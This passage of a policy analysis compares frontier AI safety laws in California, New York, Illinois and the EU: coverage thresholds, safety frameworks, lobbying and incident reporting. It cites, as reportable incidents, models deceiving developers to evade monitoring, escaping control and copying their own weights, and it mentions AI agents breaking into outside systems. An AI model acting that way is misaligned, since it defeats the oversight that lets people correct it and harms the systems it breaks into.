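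One good reason to limit compelled speech is that a government that can make a company publish its views on a disputed subject can also pressure it to adopt the official view. SpaceXAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague and would destroy the value of its trade secrets. But even some free-speech advocates side with the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in which the institute argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

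Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against SpaceXAI, expects the courts to favour California. ARI's spokesperson also thinks the company will probably lose. Both have taken California's side, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but Judge Bernal's refusal to block the law supports their view. The risk of a lawsuit can weaken a law whatever the courts decide. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask developers for facts instead of judgments, which would make a law easier to defend in court. But it would also stop the state from asking the most important question, which is whether a developer thinks its safeguards are good enough.

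### Lobbying and campaign money

SB 53 gives the clearest record of how opposition can weaken a frontier AI bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns" after the committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0:

| Provision | Earlier version | Version before the final vote |
|---|---|---|
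| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Risk assessments for internal use of models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | The legislature, on a department's advice |
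| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Legislators also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer does not have to report a theft of model weights, for example, unless it leads to death or injury.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee did not record which group won which change. Its analysis is evidence that objections influenced the bill, but it does not show whether money did. Governor Newsom had also vetoed the previous bill, which gave legislators a separate reason to make this one milder.

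Some of the changes are easy to defend. The higher revenue threshold spares smaller companies the cost of the full rules, and another amendment protects developers that make an honest mistake in a public statement. The lower penalty is harder to defend as help for small companies, because the developers subject to the strictest duties have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that.

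New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's negotiations reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban.

The companies spend heavily to influence these decisions. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on AI and other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much larger sums go to elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules instead of state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had set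 aside another $65 million for state elections.

Some political spending also supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson, the ARI president who criticised the FRONTIER Act, helped to found the group. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, but complying could cost its less careful rivals more because Anthropic already follows many of the required practices.

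These campaign donations are hard to connect to the text of a law. In November 2025, Leading the Future declared its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, but Hochul still signed the act a month later. Illinois passed its law almost unanimously in the middle of an expensive election year. Lobbyists have had more visible success weakening bills than stopping them, perhaps because few voters notice a change to a penalty clause.

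### China and the threat to leave

Opponents of strict rules often warn that the rules will help China. Trump's order on state laws describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy", and the Justice Department used the same argument against Colorado. The argument is sound for some rules. If an American developer must wait three months for a licence and a Chinese developer does not, the Chinese developer gains three months.

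The argument is weaker against the laws states have passed, since none makes a developer wait for permission. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release major models every few months. Nobody can know how fast they would have moved without the law, but there is little sign it slowed them. The clearest government-imposed interruption of 2026 came from the Trump administration itself, whose export order led Anthropic to disable two models.

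Chinese developers also face limits on what they can release. Since August 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules largely concern political and social content, so they do not show that Chinese companies test for the same dangers.

Developers have also warned that strict laws will drive them away. In August 2024, OpenAI told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. But moving its headquarters would not exempt a developer from a law that covers every company selling in the jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, including one based in San Francisco, so a developer would have to give up its European customers to avoid the Act.

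Some companies have kept products out of Europe for months:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the first American and British users got it. Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025.
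- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. It was then in a dispute with privacy regulators over training AI on Europeans' posts.

These cases support the claim that European law can keep new products from users. They provide little evidence about frontier safety rules, because the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Google and Apple faced obstacles under privacy and competition law, and Meta's most concrete dispute was also about privacy. Governments that want safety rules without such delays could start by making their privacy and competition rules more predictable.

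### Pressure from Washington on Europe and Britain

The US government has also used trade policy against foreign digital rules. In a memorandum of February 21, 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. That August he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers they should relax their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

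American officials argue that European rules fall mainly on American companies and act as a trade barrier. Most of the largest technology companies are American, so they pay many of the biggest fines. But the AI Act's model duties apply equally to Mistral, a French developer, if its models are powerful enough. The administration's trade complaints have also focused much more on digital taxes, competition law and online content rules than on tests of frontier models.

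On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone parts of the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The package did not postpone the duties on frontier developers or the Commission's power to fine them.

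American pressure may have encouraged the postponement, but European companies wanted it too. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also cited delays in the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules. Frontier developers needed such standards less because they already had the code of practice.

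The United States may have influenced Britain's AI policy, but this is hard to prove. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Press reports that month, based on unnamed Labour sources, attributed the delay of the promised AI bill to ministers' wish to stay in line with the Trump administration. A domestic fight over AI and copyright was also delaying the bill.

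Restraint did little to protect relations with Washington, if that was what ministers hoped. The two governments signed a technology agreement in September 2025, but the United States suspended work on it three months later over disputes that included Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

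## Which developers the laws cover and what they must do

Legislators in the EU and the American states decide which developers to cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's strictest duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10<sup>26</sup>, and their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU judges how well a developer reduces severe risks, while the states mostly hold it to its own safety framework.

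### Coverage in the European Union

The AI Act has two tiers. The lower one covers general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the tier if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile model below the threshold can fall inside it.

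The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, wording of July 27, 2026). The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model's autonomy and the tools it can use may determine whether it belongs in the tier, according to the European Commission's answers about AI agents.

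A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the two weeks will usually start before the model passes the threshold. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the company. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by filing a weak argument.

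The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Offering the model through a website or cloud service counts as putting it on the market. So does using it internally for a process that is essential to a service for outsiders or that affects the rights of people in the EU. However, the Act exempts research, so some work before release is not covered.

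A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own use. It also exempts anyone who strips the safeguards from a downloadable model, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

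### Coverage in the three American states

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its research into a small subsidiary.

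New York's March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities.

Smaller frontier developers do not need a safety framework, but they must still report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The revenue test is the weak point. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and escape the heavier duties because its revenue in the previous year was close to zero. Revenue is a fair measure of whether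 a company can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | General-purpose models, normally above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Heavier duties | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
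| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No |
| Can a developer above the line argue that its model is not dangerous enough? | Yes | No |

### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two when the model predicts the next token, and about four when the training program works out how to correct the prediction. A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses

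6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (17 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is just over the EU line. With ten times as many parameters and the same text, the model would just pass the states' line.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The formula gives the same figure. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those parameters count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters may therefore need no more computing than an ordinary one with 100 billion.

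The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) also describe a hardware-based method, in which the developer estimates compute from how many chips it ran, for how long and how heavily it used them. In another of their examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At that rate, a developer needs about 5.7 million chip-hours to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 24 days on 10,000 chips. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that costs around $11 million, which many companies can afford. Far fewer can afford the roughly $114 million needed to reach the states' threshold.

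### What the compute measure misses

A developer can make a capable model with relatively little compute through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. By the formula, a student model with 8 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a fortieth of the EU threshold and a four-hundredth of the states' threshold, even if the stronger model was far above both. Student models are usually weaker than their teachers overall, but they can come close on the tasks they were trained for, which could include dangerous ones.

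The EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Technology's Legal Edge explains that, under the guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. That alone does not put the variant in the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission would have to designate it.

The state laws have no such fallback, though New York's RAISE bill did when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered distilled models and, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's output. The amended act does not mention distillation. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that more legislation may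 then be needed.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Many current models reason at length before replying, and they often do better the longer they work. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 200 billion operations for each token it produces, so producing a million tokens on a hard problem instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as much computing, and may yield an answer the model could not otherwise have found. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way does count toward the training total, in the states as well as the EU.

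Training methods also improve, so a developer can reach the same ability with less computing power each year. A fixed threshold then misses models that are as capable as those it once covered. It also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, because chips get cheaper and ordinary training runs grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so.

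Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. An internal Commission plan included a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold had not changed by late July. This combination of priorities is awkward because raising the threshold would make the Commission depend more on designating dangerous models one by one, which requires good criteria.

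Legislators keep using compute thresholds because the alternatives also have problems. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, verifiable by outsiders, and clear enough for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Compute thresholds do well on all three criteria. A test of dangerous abilities measures what legislators care about, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and a developer could test half-heartedly to stay outside the law. The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models below it is the better design, provided the AI Office has the staff to spot the dangerous ones.

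### Which dangers count

Both sets of laws tie their duties to a defined kind of danger, and the EU's definition is much wider. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Manipulation of millions of voters by a model could therefore qualify even if nobody were injured.

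The states' "catastrophic risk" has to meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the harm has to come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
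- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the second item leaves out attacks that a human supervises. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack would fall outside the definition no matter how many patients died. A developer may still cover such attacks in its framework, and the leading companies test for them, but the state laws do not clearly require it. All three laws also exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

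### What developers must do in the European Union

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the results of its own evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out. Only the technical documentation requirement has much to do with severe risk. Providers of open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless their model has systemic risk.

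The main safety practices are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces its text. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
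- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain, and it does not require independent testers. *Recital 114* says providers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release, "through internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

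The code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A company that signs the chapter writes a safety framework that sorts its models into tiers of risk and states what it would accept at each tier. It must then assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable under the framework's criteria.

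Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report explaining this decision. The signatory must also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Its security must withstand insiders and outside attackers, though not hostile states. The chapter also covers AI agents, because signatories must consider a model's ability to act on its own and use tools.

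A signatory therefore still chooses its own risk tiers and definition of acceptable risk. Unlike in California, it must justify both to a regulator, which can reject them because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what it has written.

### What developers must do in the American states

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists in full. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

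The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Many companies already published such information in documents called system cards, which the law accepts. A company that redacts trade secrets or security details must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

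SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any, so a company could comply by writing that it seldom uses them. Likewise, the developer must describe how it secures its model weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Once the developer has written something definite, however, the law requires it to do what it wrote.

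The amended RAISE Act still differs from California's law in a few important ways, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. One is that the version on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects. A vague paragraph that satisfies California's law might not satisfy New York's, though no court has yet ruled on how much detail is enough.

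New York will also keep a public list of large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners. The statement is closer to a registration than to a licence, because the law does not let the supervising office refuse it on the ground that a model is unsafe. Large developers together pay the office's running costs.

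Illinois repeats most of this and adds the annual audit, starting in January 2028. The details below come from an engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. It must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

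The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These rules partly address Bullock's worry that auditors will compete to be lenient, since a company cannot pay extra for a good result. However, it can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

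| Safety practice | EU AI Act | EU code of practice (for signatories) | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty to write one as such | Write it, follow it and give it to the AI Office | Write it, follow it and publish it | As in California, from 2028 |
| Risk assessment | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess at least four named dangers; proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Describe an approach, follow it and summarise the results | As in California |
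| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Withstand insiders and attackers other than states | Describe and follow practices for unreleased weights | As in California |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Optional | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe the approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | As in California, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
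| Publication | Summary of training data | Also summaries of the framework and model reports where they help to reduce risk | Framework, changes to it, and a report on each new model | As in California, plus the redacted audit report |

The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its binding duties on frontier safety come from the EU and the American states.

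### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on August 1, 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Most are small companies or specialists with no model near 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the safety chapter affects only a few signatories. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Nvidia are not on the list.

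Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is indeed far more specific than the Act.

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. It accepted the same commitments on severe risk as OpenAI and Google.

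A developer that refuses to sign the code still has every duty in the Act, but has to prove compliance through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission decides whether those means are adequate. Meta therefore has to design its own method, explain why it is as good as the code, and accept the risk that the AI Office will disagree after the model is on sale.

The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until August 2, 2026, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That concession has ended. Signatories still get less paperwork and a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Signing does not guarantee that a developer has complied with the Act. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a European harmonised standard,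 a more official technical rule that will replace the code once it is written.

These incentives are modest but have worked fairly well. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed and that its officials have been discussing risk assessments with them since 2025. Developers signed the voluntary document because it was backed by a legal duty. They have no such choice in California, where the law contains no detailed standard to accept or refuse.

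### Self-written and prescribed standards

A legislature can prescribe a safety standard, or it can let each developer write its own and hold the developer to it. SB 53 takes the second approach. If a company released a new model after tests showed it would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the Attorney General would look at what the company had promised in its framework. If the company promised to withhold such a model, the release is a violation. If it promised only to "consider further safeguards", and it did consider them and reported this honestly, the release may be lawful.

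New York's bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, regardless of what the company had promised. Governor Hochul's negotiations removed that ban. The EU's approach falls between relying on a company's promises and banning release. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate the risk and lets them choose the method, but the AI Office can conclude that the method failed.

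Letting companies write their own safety standards avoids locking them into outdated tests, and companies that try different methods will learn more than companies that all follow the same one. Such standards are also easy to enforce, because a court can compare a promise with what the company did more easily than it can decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", which expert witnesses would dispute.

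A weakness of the state laws is that they let a company meet its own standard by lowering it. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold in its framework could raise the threshold, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days later. SB 53 does not make clear which version binds the company in the meantime, and a court might hold it to the one still on its website. But if the developer changes its framework first and releases the model a month later, the new version clearly applies.

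Vague promises are also safer for a company than precise ones. A developer that commits to a three-week study with 100 volunteers breaks the law if it runs a smaller one, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate testing". New York's requirement of detail discourages vague promises, but a company can still describe a weak safeguard in detail.

Audits do not solve this problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can expose a company that ignores its framework. An auditor who finds the framework itself too weak can discuss the company's internal controls and recommend better ways to comply, but a company that follows its framework still passes.

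*Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, defends required transparency as a starting point. This reply has some force. Before these laws, a company could quietly drop a safety commitment, and outsiders might never have known why. Now it must publish the weaker version and its reasons, which employees, customers, journalists and rivals can read. Legislators can also compare the published frameworks, see which practices most of the careful companies share, and make those compulsory for the rest.

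Publicity is a weak restraint on a company that doesn't mind criticism, however, and xAI's minimal framework already satisfies California's law. Bailey's argument therefore depends on legislators returning to strengthen the rules. New York and Illinois have prepared for this by requiring the responsible agencies to publish annual reports, from January 2028 and January 2029 respectively, with any changes they recommend to the law. California's annual advice covers only the definitions of who is subject to SB 53, and nobody is assigned to tell the legislature whether the frameworks have become too weak.

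## How regulators learn what happens inside the companies

Officials need evidence from inside a developer to know whether it follows its published safety framework. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents and summarise the risks of models they use internally. The European Commission can demand documents and answers. Employees may reveal what these channels miss, if the law protects them from dismissal. California depends heavily on such tips. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the state's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

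### Incident reports in California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
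- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can require a report before any harm has occurred, so the state may learn of stolen weights too late to warn the thief's likely targets.

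The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

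Trade associations objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law largely meets this objection by requiring little information at first and letting the developer amend its report later. But the developer does not have to update the report, so officials could be left with a brief account written before the facts were clear.

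The office accepts reports through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Officials must review every report from a developer but may ignore those from the public. They can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

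The public may see a yearly summary. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will probably be vague, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed description could easily identify one of them.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue could ignore the deadline without facing a fine under the act.

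### Risks from models used inside the company

A developer may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

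These summaries are the only regular account of unreleased models that California receives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered them particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release, while the public transparency reports cover only released models. But companies only have to summarise their assessments, and they decide what to assess and how much detail to include. Officials don't receive the underlying test results or logs.

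The summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Industry groups called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information from the state. The concern about theft is reasonable, because a description of how a model could evade its developer's monitoring might help someone exploit the same weakness. A short summary reduces that risk but also gives officials less information.

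New York and Illinois have copied this duty but give the state more control. In both, the agency has to agree to any schedule other than three months. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, also lets New York's office share the summaries with other government bodies. SB 53's information-sharing provision covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention the internal-use summaries.

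### Incident rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Their reporting period also begins earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights New York's "reasonable belief" standard, under which a developer must report once it has enough facts to believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same rule.

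Suppose a company finds strong signs of an incident on a Monday and spends three weeks confirming them. A report would be due by Thursday in New York and Illinois. In California, the company could argue that it did not "discover" the incident until the investigation ended, which would put the deadline five weeks after the first signs. No court has decided whether that argument works.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois developers must report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General, who can sue, therefore gets a copy from the start. In California, the report goes to an emergency office, which may forward it.

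The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay".

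The code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines for the companies that signed its safety chapter. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, whereas California requires no follow-up.

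| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised yearly report from January 2027 |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Anonymised yearly report from January 2028 |
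| Illinois (from January 2027) | The same | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Anonymised yearly report from January 2029 |
| European Union | A serious incident, defined by harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | No regular public report |
| United Kingdom | No rule for frontier models | – | – | – |

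All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. The American and European definitions cover different events. If a model gave a poisoner advice that led to three deaths, the EU would require a report, but the states probably would not, because three deaths fall far short of a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model. If a model systematically deceived the staff monitoring it and nothing else happened, the states might require a report and the EU probably would not. A good statute would include both kinds of event, because regulators need evidence of real harm as well as warnings that give them time to prevent it.

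A single federal reporting system could eventually replace the state ones. California and New York can designate federal rules at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows those rules then satisfies the state's requirements. Illinois has a similar provision, but only for a federal system that also includes independent audits.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request information from the provider of a general-purpose model without waiting for the company to report something. It can ask for the technical documents that the Act already requires, or for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies.

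In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission can demand an urgent reply or allow months for a complicated one. The company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Commission can fine the company for such an answer, or for not replying, without first proving that its model is dangerous. The Commission does not have to publish the request or the reply.

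For the year before this power began in August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not fine a company for avoiding a question. Its staff held technical dialogues with developers about their models and risk assessments. These talks probably still helped, because an official who knows which tests a company runs and what it records can later ask for a particular document. The Act still lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a formal request.

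Requests work best when officials already have some idea of what went wrong, as in 2026, when the Commission questioned developers after their AI agents had broken into outside systems. They are less useful for finding a problem that nobody outside the company suspects. SB 53 does not give California an equivalent power to question developers routinely, but the state's Attorney General can use general subpoena powers to investigate a suspected violation.

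### The Scientific Panel

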